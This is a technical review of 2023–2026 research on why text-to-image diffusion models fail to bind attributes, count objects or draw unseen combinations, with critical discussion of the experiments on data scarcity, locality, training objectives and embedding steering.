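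### Newer models with stronger encoders

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use T5, a better text encoder, as well as CLIP, but they still put colours on the wrong objects. This suggests that CLIP isn't the only cause. In *ORCA*, Hemmat, Vali Sanian and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that the necessary information is present but "misaligned". T5 represents sentence structure in a form suited to language, and the denoising objective doesn't directly reward the image network for connecting that structure to the image's layout.

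To test this, they added a second training objective that pushes the image network's internal state towards DINOv2's compressed description of the finished picture. DINOv2 is a network that learned to represent images without captions. The difference between the T5 and CLIP embeddings determines which part of the state the objective compares with this description. A model with 458 million parameters scored 0.291 on GenEval after 200,000 training steps, higher than the best comparison model scored after 400,000. The largest gains were in attribute binding, position and prompts with several objects.

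This supports the idea that training can limit a model even when its encoder is good. But 0.291 is a very low score, and in models this weak, almost anything that speeds up learning might improve binding. Hemmat and colleagues also cite an ablation as evidence that the T5–CLIP difference matters, but the ablation affected FID, which doesn't measure binding.

Experiments on trained models also suggest that image networks don't fully use the text they receive. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) shifted the key vectors for an object's word inside the image network in the direction typical of words whose objects were missing from the picture. This made FLUX more likely to draw the object. FLUX's score rose from 0.81 to 0.92 on prompts with two objects, and from 0.18 to 0.40 on prompts with six. The text encoder's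 output was unchanged, so it must already have contained enough information to draw many of the missing objects.

The same intervention raised FLUX's score for giving objects the right colours only from 0.792 to 0.801, while its scores for shapes and textures rose by 0.06 to 0.08. A model can apparently have the information it needs to draw an object and still give it the wrong colour, so fixing neglect may not fix poor binding.

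In *TexTailor*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Qwen-Image on 633 prompts about colour, shape and position. These transformers are stacks of blocks that each process the text and the picture together. Li and colleagues changed one block at a time by removing it, setting its text input to zero, or doubling the strength of that input.

Setting the text to zero generally did more damage than removing the whole block, especially in the early blocks. Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on the text throughout the early part of the network. But some of the damage may come from the zeros themselves, which a block never receives as input during training and may respond to unpredictably.

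Colour, shape and position depended on much the same blocks. This is consistent with the specialised heads that Wang and colleagues found, since each block contains many heads. Strengthening the text in selected blocks raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's GenEval score from 66.4% to 71.6% without changing the encoder. So the network had not been fully using the text, but the improvement closed only about 15% of the gap to a perfect score. Qwen-Image, which started from a stronger baseline, gained less.

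### Making the prompt explicit

The largest improvement in Qwen-Image came from changing the text. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaced ordinary captions with structured records. Each object has its own entry listing its attributes, actions and bounding-box coordinates, and separate fields describe how the objects relate to one another. A language model turns the user's request into such a record. For a red apple, "red" appears inside the apple's entry and the box shows where the apple goes, so the image network doesn't have to infer either from the grammar of a sentence.

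Chen and colleagues retrained Qwen-Image on these records. To check that the extra training did not cause the improvement, they also retrained the same network and prompt-writing model with ordinary prose, using the same images and amount of training.

| Version of Qwen-Image | GenEval 2 | CoReBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official version with its own prompt rewriter | 52.8 | 74.7 |
| Retrained with prose | 56.2 | 76.1 |
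| Retrained with structured records | 72.5 | 85.2 |

(GenEval 2 is scored here by a program that gives a low mark if any part of the prompt is wrong. CoReBench tests composition and reasoning.)

Retraining with prose raised the GenEval 2 score by only 3.4 points, and the structured records added another 16.3. The architecture was the same in every case, so the design of Qwen-Image's attention layers did not keep the score at 56.2.

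The original image network may still have been using its text poorly. Chen and colleagues retrained the network, and it may have learned to use attention differently. The language model also took over part of the task by choosing the layout before the image network starts. The records are better organised but also contain more information, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the organisation.

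Chen and colleagues also trained versions of another model, BAGEL, on increasingly complete records. Adding the boxes raised the GenEval 2 score from 46.8 to 48.7. Adding changing attributes, such as actions, raised it from 49.7 to 52.9, and adding depth and relations raised it to 55.2. Details of how each object was photographed added 2.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from information other than coordinates. Describing the same facts in more words hardly changed the training loss.

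## What lets a model draw combinations it never saw?

A more detailed prompt helps only if the image network can draw the parts in the same picture. No training set contains every combination of objects, colours and positions, so a model has to build many scenes from parts it learned from other pictures. Researchers test this ability by leaving chosen combinations out of a small model's training data.

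### Needing every skill at once

In an early study of this kind, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained a U-Net to draw pictures of a single circle or triangle, either red or blue and either large or small. It took three binary numbers as input instead of a text prompt. The training set covered four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one property.

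The model learned the four training combinations first. Around the 20th pass through the data, it began to draw combinations one change away from those. Around the 40th pass, it suddenly learned to draw the small blue triangle, which is two changes away.

According to Okawa and colleagues, the delay occurs because a new combination needs every component skill at once. If the errors are independent, the success rates multiply, so a model that gets shape, colour and size each right 50% of the time gets all three right 12.5% of the time (0.5³). At 80% per skill the figure is 51%, and at 95% it is 86%. The score for the combination therefore stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply.

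They also give a simple model of learning. If a network has a chance p of acquiring each skill at each step and never forgets one, the probability that it has all n skills after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If a model has a 5% chance of learning each skill at each step, it needs 32 steps for an 80% chance of having learned one skill, 52 for three skills and 75 for ten. Combinations therefore appear later than single skills, but each additional skill adds less delay than the one before.

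The experiment is weaker evidence for this account than it looks. Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the outputs of three classifiers, so the multiplication is built into the score. The model also learned colour much later than shape and size, and this one late skill accounts for much of the sudden jump.

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills fail independently. They trained a small diffusion transformer on size, position, shape and colour together, then requested values outside the training range for one property at a time. With an out-of-range size, accuracy on the other three properties stayed at 100%. An out-of-range position reduced accuracy on shape to 32% and on size to 79.5%, while colour stayed at 100%. Independence is therefore a reasonable approximation for most skills, but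 not for position.

### More objects than the training pictures contained

A harder test is to request more objects than any training picture had. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained U-Nets on 1.5 million pictures from CLEVR, a program that renders simple solid objects on a plain surface. Each picture had one to three objects, and the networks also received information about the objects' locations. Bradley then specified up to 12 locations and counted the objects the networks drew.

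The pictures and the image network stayed the same, and only the format of the object locations changed. One model received a 16 by 16 grid showing how many objects were centred in each cell. A second received the same grid with only one randomly chosen object marked. A third received the coordinates of all the objects in a ten-slot list, with each object in a random slot. The table shows the largest number of objects each model could draw. Its last two rows come from a modified network, explained below.

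| How the network received the locations | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, all objects marked | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid, one object marked | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of all objects | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid, one object marked, locality enforced | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List of all objects, locality enforced | – | 9 | – |

The standard is generous, because a model passes at a given number if it draws exactly that many objects at least half the time and comes within two of it at least 90% of the time. The program that counted the objects could not count beyond ten, so any result of ten may be an underestimate.

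The second model's failure is unsurprising, since it never received more than one location in training. The full grid and the list are more interesting to compare, because both contain the location of every object. Each number in the grid always refers to the same part of the picture, whereas a slot in the list can hold any location. The grid's fixed positions may make it easier for the network to learn which part of the picture each input concerns, though Bradley did not test why the two formats gave different results.

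### Local conditional scores

Bradley's explanation extends the patch theory, in which each pixel depends on few other pixels, to the conditions that a prompt sets. A score is a local conditional score if the update at each pixel depends on only a few other pixels and only a few of the conditions. In symbols, the score at pixel i is

s_i(x | c) = ∂/∂x_i log p(x_{N_i} | c_{L_i})

Here x is the noisy picture and c is the full set of conditions. The score at pixel i depends only on the pixels in N_i and the conditions in L_i, and both sets can change with the noise level. In an unrestricted score, N_i is the whole picture and L_i includes every condition. In a "local" score, N_i must be small, but its pixels need not be neighbours.

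Such scores belong to pictures made of independent parts. Suppose each condition c_j controls its own region M_j, and the regions don't overlap. The distribution of pictures is then a product:

p(x | c_1, …, c_k) = p(x_rest | ∅) · p(x_{M_1} | c_1) · … · p(x_{M_k} | c_k)

where x_rest is everything outside the regions in use. Bradley calls this a conditional projective composition and proves that a distribution has this form exactly when its score is local in the matching way, with each pixel depending only on its own region and that region's condition.

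One direction of the proof starts by taking the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum with one term per region. The score at a pixel in M_1 is the derivative of this sum with respect to that pixel. The pixel appears in only one term, so the derivatives of the others are zero, and the score there depends only on the pixels in M_1 and on c_1. Diffusion adds noise to each pixel independently, so the noisy pictures have the same product form and the argument holds at every noise level.

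In the other direction, suppose the score is local, and take a pixel i in M_1 and a pixel k in M_2. Changing pixel k does not change the score at pixel i, which means that

∂² log p / ∂x_i ∂x_k = 0

If this holds for every pair of pixels from different regions, log p must be a sum of functions, one for each region. Each function depends only on its own region's condition, because the score in that region does. Exponentiating the sum gives p as a product of one factor per region.

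This explains how a model can draw more objects than its training pictures contain. A scene with nine objects is a product of nine object terms and a background term, and the network can learn each term from scenes with one to three objects, without having to learn anything about the number nine.

The proof shows which distributions have local scores, but not that a model will learn them, and the list model evidently did not. The CLEVR pictures also fit the product form only roughly, since objects can hide or shade one another. Bradley shows that a local score still gives approximately the right distribution when the parts depend only slightly on one another, and that adding noise weakens these dependencies. A network could therefore compose the layout of a scene early in sampling, when noise is high, and leave details such as shadows until later.

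### Forcing the network to be local

Bradley measured locality in the trained models by removing one location at a time and recording how much the output changed at each pixel. In the model that reached seven objects, the pixels around each object responded at high noise almost entirely to that object's own location. In the other two, pixels near a requested location either responded to none of the locations or responded to several distant ones. At low noise, the output of all three models depended on nearby pixels and not on the locations. Across a wider set of models, measured at different stages of training, those with more local conditions also generalised further beyond their training range.

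That is only a correlation, so Bradley modified the network to make it local. The new version processes the picture one cell at a time. For each cell, the network receives a 40-by-40-pixel patch of the 128-by-128-pixel picture, the patch's position, and the requested locations that fall inside the patch. It denoises the patch and keeps only the central cell.

With this change, the model that had received one marked object went from two objects to nine, and the list model went from three to nine. Even a model trained only on single-object pictures could draw five, while the standard network always drew one. When Bradley enlarged the patches to the size of the picture, the one-marker model failed again, so the improvement comes from the restricted view rather than from working cell by cell. A small patch seldom contains many objects, so even in a crowded scene most patches look like patches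 from the training pictures.

Neither model reliably drew exactly nine objects. When Bradley requested nine, the one-marker model drew exactly nine in 34% of pictures and ten in 31%. The extra objects probably come from its training, in which patches without a marker could still contain an object. The list model drew at least nine in only 43% of pictures, below the stated standard of 50%, and often put them in the wrong places. But the original versions could not get past three, so the experiment is good evidence that locality can produce this kind of generalisation, though it doesn't show that every model that generalises does so this way.

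### When nobody supplies the locations

In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) point out that most prompts don't include coordinates, so they regard Bradley's setting as less comparable with ordinary image generation. They trained U-Nets and diffusion transformers on rendered scenes without supplying coordinates, and left out a growing share of the possible combinations.

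Accuracy on the missing combinations fell as more of them were left out of training, and increasing the training set to 100,000 pictures helped only somewhat. The model was most robust at pairing colours with objects, less so at counting, and least so at spatial relations. When half the combinations were missing, its errors in colour and number were usually close to the right answer, such as one sphere too many. Its errors in spatial relations had no clear pattern, which suggests that the transformer had not learned position as a separate property that it could combine with any colour. Another test used pairs of everyday objects that never appeared together in training, and the model often drew only one of them.

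Jeong and colleagues also found that counting improved sharply when they arranged the objects in the training pictures in fixed cells around a circle. This fits Bradley's account, because a network can then draw a given number of objects by filling that many cells. Without a fixed layout, it must first determine where the objects go, and each position depends on all the others.

Sethi and colleagues trained transformers on pictures of two to seven circles, giving them the number of circles but not their locations, and then requested zero, one, eight or nine. Average accuracy was 52.5%, but results varied widely between training runs, and one of the three runs failed at every new number except zero. A U-Net of the same size averaged 79.6%. So a network given only a number may fail even when the request is just one or two objects outside its training range.

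For properties such as colour and shape, Sethi and colleagues got better results from a fixed number of training pictures by covering more combinations than by showing each one more often. The model drew about 40% of new pairings correctly when each shape appeared with two colours on average, and all of them when each shape appeared with six or more. But for shape combined with count, accuracy on shape was only 10% even when the training set covered three quarters of the combinations, mostly because the model drew objects that touched and merged.

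Bradley also found some generalisation without coordinates. A model that received only a list of colours, and trained on one to five objects, drew all seven requested colours in 16 of 64 pictures. This met a more lenient standard, which required full success in only a quarter of pictures. A colour isn't tied to a fixed region of the picture, so any independent parts in this model must lie in its internal representation.

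### Continuous and discrete training objectives

A model's ability to draw new combinations may also depend on what it has to predict in training. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, compared a diffusion transformer with MaskGIT, a model that represents a picture as a grid of codes from a fixed vocabulary. MaskGIT learns by predicting which code belongs in each hidden position, whereas a diffusion model learns by predicting continuous values.

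The two models differ in several ways, so Farid and colleagues changed one design choice at a time, using the same eight kinds of shape as Okawa and colleagues. The diffusion transformer could draw new combinations with either a continuous or a discrete image compressor. MAR, which predicts hidden parts of the picture but keeps the diffusion objective, could too. GIVT, which predicts continuous values without diffusion, was somewhat worse but still far better than MaskGIT. Performance dropped sharply with the last change, from predicting continuous values to predicting categories.

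MaskGIT still did poorly with every combination of learning rate, depth, batch size and training length tested. The gap also appeared between two models that generate a picture piece by piece in a fixed order. On the hardest combination of shape and colour, the continuous version scored 46.9% and the discrete one 6.2%. A model can therefore combine shapes and colours in new ways without diffusion, but a continuous objective seems to help a great deal.

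Farid and colleagues also replaced the exact properties with text encoded by CLIP, and then with text that left some properties out.

| Model and description | Trained combinations | One change away | Two changes away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion transformer, exact properties | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Diffusion transformer, text | 74.2% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| Diffusion transformer, incomplete text | 76.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |
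| MaskGIT, exact properties | 85.6% | 52.4% | 0.7% |
| MaskGIT, text | 84.1% | 52.0% | 1.6% |

Text made the diffusion transformer less accurate even on combinations from its training set, so novelty doesn't explain all of the drop in accuracy. Incomplete text, by contrast, left accuracy on the trained combinations about the same but almost eliminated success on the hardest new one. If captions sometimes omit a property, the network has to infer what varies from the pictures alone, and it tends to produce the nearest combination in its training set. This may be one reason Qwen-Image improved so much when Chen and colleagues retrained it on more complete descriptions.

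It is unclear why continuous objectives help, but Farid and colleagues suspect that they make it easier for a network to represent each property separately. To test this, they gave MaskGIT a second objective, predicting the continuous internal representation of hidden parts of the picture. The modified model was better at new combinations, and it had evidently separated colour from shape better than the ordinary MaskGIT had. Switching off its neurons associated with colour reduced accuracy by 38 percentage points on combinations that varied in colour, but by only 5 on those that varied in shape. In the ordinary MaskGIT, the reductions were 18 and 15 points.

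The experiments have two weaknesses. A model that predicts categories also receives categories as input, so the study can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the input. The advantage was also much smaller on real photographs. Farid and colleagues tested 100 faces per model, each with a combination of sex, hair colour and expression that was absent from training, and checked whether the most similar real photograph had the requested combination. It did for 27% of the diffusion transformer's faces, 21% of MaskGIT's and 31% of those from MaskGIT with the second objective.

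### Evidence from SDXL

Bradley looked for local conditional scores in SDXL, using a prompt for a photograph with a horse in the centre, a dog to its left and a cat to its right. Each pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels, especially at low noise. But replacing the embedding of one word at a time with padding had nearly the same effect across the picture. The word "dog" had no more influence on the left than elsewhere. SDXL also rarely put all three animals in the right places, as the theory predicts for a model without local conditional scores.

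However, the test may miss some of the locality, because information about the dog can also reach the image network through the embeddings of later words and padding tokens.

The parts of a prompt could still be independent inside the network even if they overlap in the picture. In theory, the average changes that different concepts make to the network's activity should then be perpendicular to each other, with a cosine similarity of zero. Bradley measured the similarity for 24 prompts about animals, art styles, foods and accessories. It was 0.41 to 0.47 for concepts in the same category and 0.27 to 0.33 for concepts in different categories.

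Bradley interprets this as quantitative evidence for independent parts, but the evidence is weak. The similarity between categories is lower, as expected, but far from zero. Even a similarity of zero would not establish independence, because other kinds of structure can also produce perpendicular changes. The ratio between the two similarities was 1.4 to 1.6 inside the network, compared with 1.42 in the finished pixels, so the internal representation separates the concepts only slightly better than the pictures do.

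SDXL's training data is not public, so Bradley also examined a model trained on a known set of 50 million Flickr images. A search of the captions turned up a picture of a mural showing a cat eating sushi, so "a cat eating sushi" was not new to the model. The search turned up nothing like "a cow jumping over a candlestick", yet the model drew some plausible versions. Full-size models can therefore produce at least some new combinations, but this doesn't show that they use local conditional scores to do it.

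### Scenes that don't divide into parts

The theory fits separate objects on a plain surface unusually well, because each occupies its own region. A word like "watercolour" changes every pixel, so it has no region of its own. In "a cat eating sushi with chopsticks", the position of the paw depends on the chopsticks, so the model can't draw the two independently. "Without bananas" applies everywhere a banana might appear. Numbers pose the same problem, because in a picture of thirteen eggs, the room for the last egg depends on the other twelve.

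A network could still handle such prompts if it learned an internal representation in which style and content are separate. Bradley points out that this is much harder to learn, because the network has to find the representation, learn to translate it back into a picture, and adjust both to the noise level.

Another approach is to combine the conditions during sampling. The sampler runs the denoiser once for each condition and adds up the changes that the conditions make to the score:

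s(x | ∅) + Σ [s(x | c_j) − s(x | ∅)]

If the parts are independent, each difference is zero outside its own region and the sum is exactly right. Otherwise, the sum can be badly wrong. In an earlier paper, *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025), Bradley and four co-authors found that adding scores could combine more than five objects in settings that roughly met their conditions for independence. In a setting that did not meet those conditions, attempts to combine many objects often produced none.

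Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) argue in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* that better sampling often can't fix failures to combine conditions. A picture that satisfies several conditions may be very unusual for each one alone, and a network's score is least reliable on pictures unlike those it trained on. In their experiments, errors in the score often did more harm than the approximation in the sampling formula, and a method designed to correct the approximation made these errors worse. Their favourable case is a scene with separate regions, such as a couch below a painting on a wall.

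## Is a failed concept missing from the data or out of the prompt's reach?

A model can combine parts in new ways only if it has learned the parts. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives the prompt "an image of a beaker", it sometimes draws something else. It may never have learned what a beaker looks like, because too few of its training images showed one, or it may be able to draw a beaker but the prompt doesn't trigger that ability. Extra training images could help in both cases, but if the model can already draw a beaker, a developer may be able to fix the problem without retraining it.

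### 247,430 failing combinations

In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for failures automatically. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 758 nouns, first alone, then with one and then two of 437 attributes, such as colours, materials and actions. The model generated 25 images for each combination, and a vision-language model picked the best description of each image from a list of similar options. A combination counted as a failure if its success rate was below 80%. The search then skipped every longer combination that contained it, because a model that can't draw a screwdriver is unlikely to be able to draw a rusty screwdriver.

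| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5, tested | Failed | SDXL Turbo, tested | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noun alone | 758 | 162 (21%) | 758 | 91 (12%) |
| Noun and one attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 (84%) | 150,170 | 108,111 (72%) |
| Noun and two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 (44%) | 889,487 | 331,740 (37%) |

SDXL Turbo has more failures in total because it passed more of the short prompts, so the search tested it on more long ones. The failure rate drops with two attributes because the search combined two only if the model had passed with each of them separately.

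Many of these failures are partial. A prompt that gave colours for a clock and its background was counted as a failure for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the model succeeded 57% of the time, so it can evidently draw the combination. The automatic judge's labels matched people's on only about 85% of attributes, compared with 96% of nouns, so some of the attribute failures near the cut-off are probably labelling errors.

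To look for a cause, the team counted nouns and attributes in a random sample of one million examples from LAION-2B-en, part of Stable Diffusion's training data. Those the model drew poorly were rarer on average. The team then attributed a failure to scarcity if the noun's frequency was below a chosen fraction of the average. A substantial share of the nouns that failed on their own met this criterion. The model also failed on "badminton" and "sensor", although both were fairly common.

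This evidence is weaker than the size of the search suggests. A few very common words pull the average up, so most words fall below it, probably including many that the model draws well. The team reported this breakdown only for the 162 nouns that failed on their own, which are less than 0.1% of the failures. The sample is too small to do the same for combinations. It contains about one in 2,300 of the dataset's captions, so a combination with 1,000 training images would probably not appear in it.

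### Rare compared with what?

*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) tests this more directly by changing the training data. The researchers took a diffusion transformer whose training set had no pianos or submarines and trained it further on pictures of each, but none that showed both. They then requested the two together in 25 prompts. They did the same with volcanoes and twins.

| Pair | Images of the common concept | Images of the rare concept | Success |
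| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piano and submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
| | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| | 500 | 500 | 64% |

Using five times as much data in the same proportions made no clear difference. But removing 99% of the piano pictures, while keeping the number of submarine pictures the same, nearly tripled the success rate.

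Every run had 20,000 training steps, and submarines made up half of the training examples in the balanced set instead of 1%, so the model trained on them about 50 times as often. This may explain the result. As with copied photographs, an image's share of the training examples seems to matter more than the number of images. The experiment covers only two pairs, and 20% is five pictures out of 25, but the effect is large for both pairs.

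Imbalanced training data may also cause failures at sampling time. *RADIANCE* (2026) attributes some failures to "prior dominance", in which the usual look of a common object suppresses a rare attribute. A model that can draw dolphins and thorns may still draw an ordinary dolphin when the prompt specifies a thorny one. If so, the training data caused the failure even though the model learned both concepts.

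### Objects that appear in only one position

A dataset can contain thousands of plates and still have none on the right-hand side of another object. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, proposed two measures of such gaps. Completeness is the share of objects that occur at least once in a given position, averaged over the positions. Balance measures how evenly each object is spread across the positions:

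balance = −Σ p_j · log p_j / log M

Here M is the number of positions and p_j is the share of the object's appearances in position j. With two positions, an object always on the left scores 0, one on the left three quarters of the time scores 0.81, and one split evenly scores 1. The dataset's balance is the average score over all objects.

The team calculated both measures for positions in the picture and for grammatical roles in the caption. These can differ, because "a plate left of a cup" and "a cup right of a plate" describe the same picture but have different grammatical subjects.

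They then trained U-Nets to draw one icon above another and tested them on new pairs. If some icons never appeared in one of the two positions, accuracy never reached 100%, and with few icons it levelled off below 50%. With complete and balanced data, accuracy reached 100%, even though the training set covered relatively few of the possible pairs. Skewed grammatical roles mostly slowed learning.

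With photographs of 15 objects placed side by side, accuracy on new pairs was 18.75% for the least complete training set and 48.64% for a complete and balanced one with similar coverage. But the relationship wasn't smooth, as a complete set with a balance of 0.73 gave the worst result, 10.17%. The full collection had 308 photographs, so the results may depend heavily on which pairs happened to be left out.

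The most common error, found in 41.9% of the images the team sorted by type, was drawing the right objects in the wrong order. These models had learned both objects, but their training data had a gap in how the objects were arranged, which counting words in captions would not reveal.

### Comparing the concepts in real and generated images

*Failure Atlas* can find failures only for words on its list. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used a method that needs no list. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B and generated a new image from each caption with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky, another open model. DINOv2 converted all the images into vectors, and a sparse autoencoder split these into 32,000 features. The score for feature k is

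δ(k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the feature's average activity in the generated images minus its average activity in the real ones. A score of 0.5 means that the two are equal. If the average is 3 in real images and 0.5 in generated ones, Δ is −2.5 and the score is 0.08. The team called a feature suppressed if its score was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9, and used the term "conceptual blindspots" for both.

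All four models left out the solid white areas of documents and drew the shadows under animals too dark. Wood-textured backgrounds and palm trees were also exaggerated. Only Kandinsky left out pans and bird feeders, and only Stable Diffusion 1.5 left out glossy DVD discs. In every model, the distribution of scores leaned towards omission.

Features that were rare in the real images tended to have larger gaps, which supports the view that scarce data cause many of the gaps. But scarcity can't easily explain why the models differ. The two Stable Diffusion versions' scores had a correlation of 0.82, while Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores had a correlation of only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. According to Bohacek and colleagues, all four models learned from LAION-5B or its subsets or derivatives. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned to draw bird feeders from that collection, Kandinsky's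 training data probably contained pictures of them too, although the subsets may have differed.

### Could the autoencoder create the gaps?

The autoencoder could produce some of these gaps by itself. It learned its features from 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and no generated images. If a generated object has slightly unusual textures, the matching feature may respond weakly even though a person would recognise the object. The autoencoder also allows only five features to be active for each small part of an image. If a diffusion model exaggerates wood texture, that could push another feature out of the top five, and the concept would appear to be missing from the image.

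Autoencoders often learn different features each time someone trains them. Bohacek and colleagues reduced this separate problem by requiring each feature's direction to be a mixture of vectors from real photographs. However, this ties the features even more closely to real photographs, so they may still respond weakly to generated ones. One could check for this by running real photographs through an image generator's compressor and decoder and seeing which features fade, since the resulting pictures still contain all their objects.

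The cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9 are also somewhat arbitrary, because the score depends on a scaling factor that differs between analyses. This factor sets how steeply the score changes with Δ. Changing it leaves the ranking of the features the same but alters how many count as blind spots.

The captions are probably a bigger problem. Web captions leave out much of what their photographs show. If the caption of a garden photograph doesn't mention the bird feeder, a model that draws the garden without one has followed its prompt, but the score still counts the missing feeder as an omission. *DIMCIM* (2025) gives a similar example. Across many objects, the attributes in images from plain prompts closely matched those in the training images, with a correlation of 0.85. Flying birds were an exception, since they were fairly common in the training images but absent from the model's pictures when the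 prompt didn't mention flying. Their absence is little evidence about whether the model can draw a flying bird when the prompt asks for one.

To test two of their findings, Bohacek and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 prompts about bird feeders and 50 about glossy DVD discs. They generated five images from each prompt and inspected them by eye. Kandinsky generally failed to draw a complete bird feeder but could draw the discs, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw a bird feeder but generally failed on the discs. These two omissions are therefore real and not the result of awkward wording. The team gave no success rates, and most of the other features haven't been tested this way.

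### Abilities that appear before prompts can use them

Repeated prompting can't show that a model lacks an ability. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) found a stage of training at which small diffusion models could draw something that ordinary prompts didn't produce. The researchers trained the models on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested them on small blue ones. Besides ordinary prompts, they tried adding more of the "blue" direction to the model's internal vectors, and giving the model a stronger blue as input than it had received in training.

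Both interventions began to work after about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. Ordinary prompts began to work after about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others. No method worked before step 6,000, so the interventions can't simply force a model to draw just anything.

Park and colleagues also put the input-processing part of a finished model into versions of the same model from earlier in training. Ordinary prompts then started to work at about the same training step as the interventions had. The last stage of training had therefore mostly connected the input to an ability the image network already had.

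On celebrity photographs, the gap between prompting and intervening never closed. The training set contained no women in hats, and prompts for one still failed after two million training steps, whereas accuracy with interventions began to rise after about 500,000.

Prompts also took longer to work when captions were incomplete. Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from half the captions of red triangles and then requested blue triangles. With the exaggerated input, accuracy reached 100% after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. When the word was missing from all of those captions, the models drew red triangles even when the prompt specified blue. They compare this to a large image generator that drew a red strawberry when they requested a yellow one, since captions rarely mention that a strawberry is red.

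They also found that models learned a property sooner when it changed the pixels more, for instance when the red and blue were further apart in colour. This could be one reason frequency alone doesn't predict which concepts fail. A common concept may still be hard to learn if it makes only a small visual difference.

### What steering can reach

Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, examined which faults in the training data put a concept beyond the reach of prompts, and which put it beyond steering as well. They trained small U-Nets on 54,000 pictures of two overlapping shapes, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". To steer a finished model, they collected pictures of the target and searched for a vector v that minimised

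‖ε − ε(x_t, E + v)‖²

on average over those pictures. Here E is the prompt's embeddings, x_t is a noisy picture of the target and ε on its own is the true noise. This is the ordinary training objective, but only v changes and the network stays frozen. They also tried adding a vector in the middle of the U-Net, which worked less consistently.

Researchers introduced three obstacles into the training data, one at a time: too few examples of a concept, captions that left properties out, and two concepts that always appeared together.

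| Training data | Prompting | Steering through the text embedding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | Above 90% | Above 90% |
| No squares in front | Fails | Above 50% |
| Blue shapes at the back always circles, and circles there always blue | Mostly fails to separate them | Moderately successful |
| Captions with fewer than two of the four properties | Worse than steering | Below 30% |

As the team made a concept scarcer, accuracy fell only slightly until the concept appeared in about 1% of the pictures, or about 540, and then fell sharply. In a test on 16,000 celebrity photographs, with hats as the scarce concept, the threshold was a similar percentage, or about 160 photographs.

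The 1% figure can't apply directly to a model like Stable Diffusion. Only 0.15% of its English captions, about 3.45 million, contain the word "walking", yet it draws people walking without difficulty. A dataset with thousands of concepts also can't give each of them 1% of its pictures. The finding that there may be a threshold is more useful than the figure itself, because it implies that a few extra examples could rescue a concept just below the threshold.

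A dataset with no squares in front is incomplete by Chang and colleagues' measure, and prompting failed, as they would predict. But steering often produced the missing arrangement. Chang and colleagues tested their own models only with prompts, so some of those models may have been able to draw arrangements they seemed unable to learn.

When two concepts always occurred together in the training data, adding a few counterexamples helped a lot. After blue shapes that weren't circles were added, the model quickly learned to draw others like them. It also seemed to get better at drawing circles that weren't blue, even though the added images included none.

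Vague captions were the hardest obstacle. If the training captions never mentioned the colour of the back shape, the model still drew back shapes in various colours, but neither prompting nor steering could reliably control which colour appeared. With the photographs, leaving either sex or hats out of the captions reduced accuracy to about 50%, and leaving out both reduced it to about 25%, which matches chance in each case. The model can still draw each version, so a user could generate several images and keep the right one. With three equally likely colours, ten images would include the desired colour 98% of the time.

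The failure with vague captions also suggests that the steering vector did not produce the other results by supplying something the model had not learned. This was a concern because the vector contains 5,120 numbers and the search fits it to pictures of the target. If the vector could easily supply new concepts, it should have worked whatever the captions contained.

The team then tried steering Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 200 example pictures for each concept. The word "beaker" occurs in about 52,000 captions, and steering turned several unrelated pictures into recognisable beakers. The phrase "walking left" occurs in only 431 captions, and steering people to the left mostly failed and sometimes turned them to the right. Results for a black-and-white rainbow were mixed. Some pictures showed a grey arc, some lost the rainbow, some looked like wood grain and others stayed in colour. These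 are comparisons by eye, without success rates, but they follow the same pattern as the results from the small models.

### Telling the explanations apart

The number of training images doesn't settle whether a model never learned a concept or learned it but can't reliably produce it from a prompt. Beakers are scarce in the training data and prompts often fail to produce them, yet Stable Diffusion 1.5 can draw them. Scarcity may weaken the link between a word and an object well before it prevents the model from learning to draw the object.

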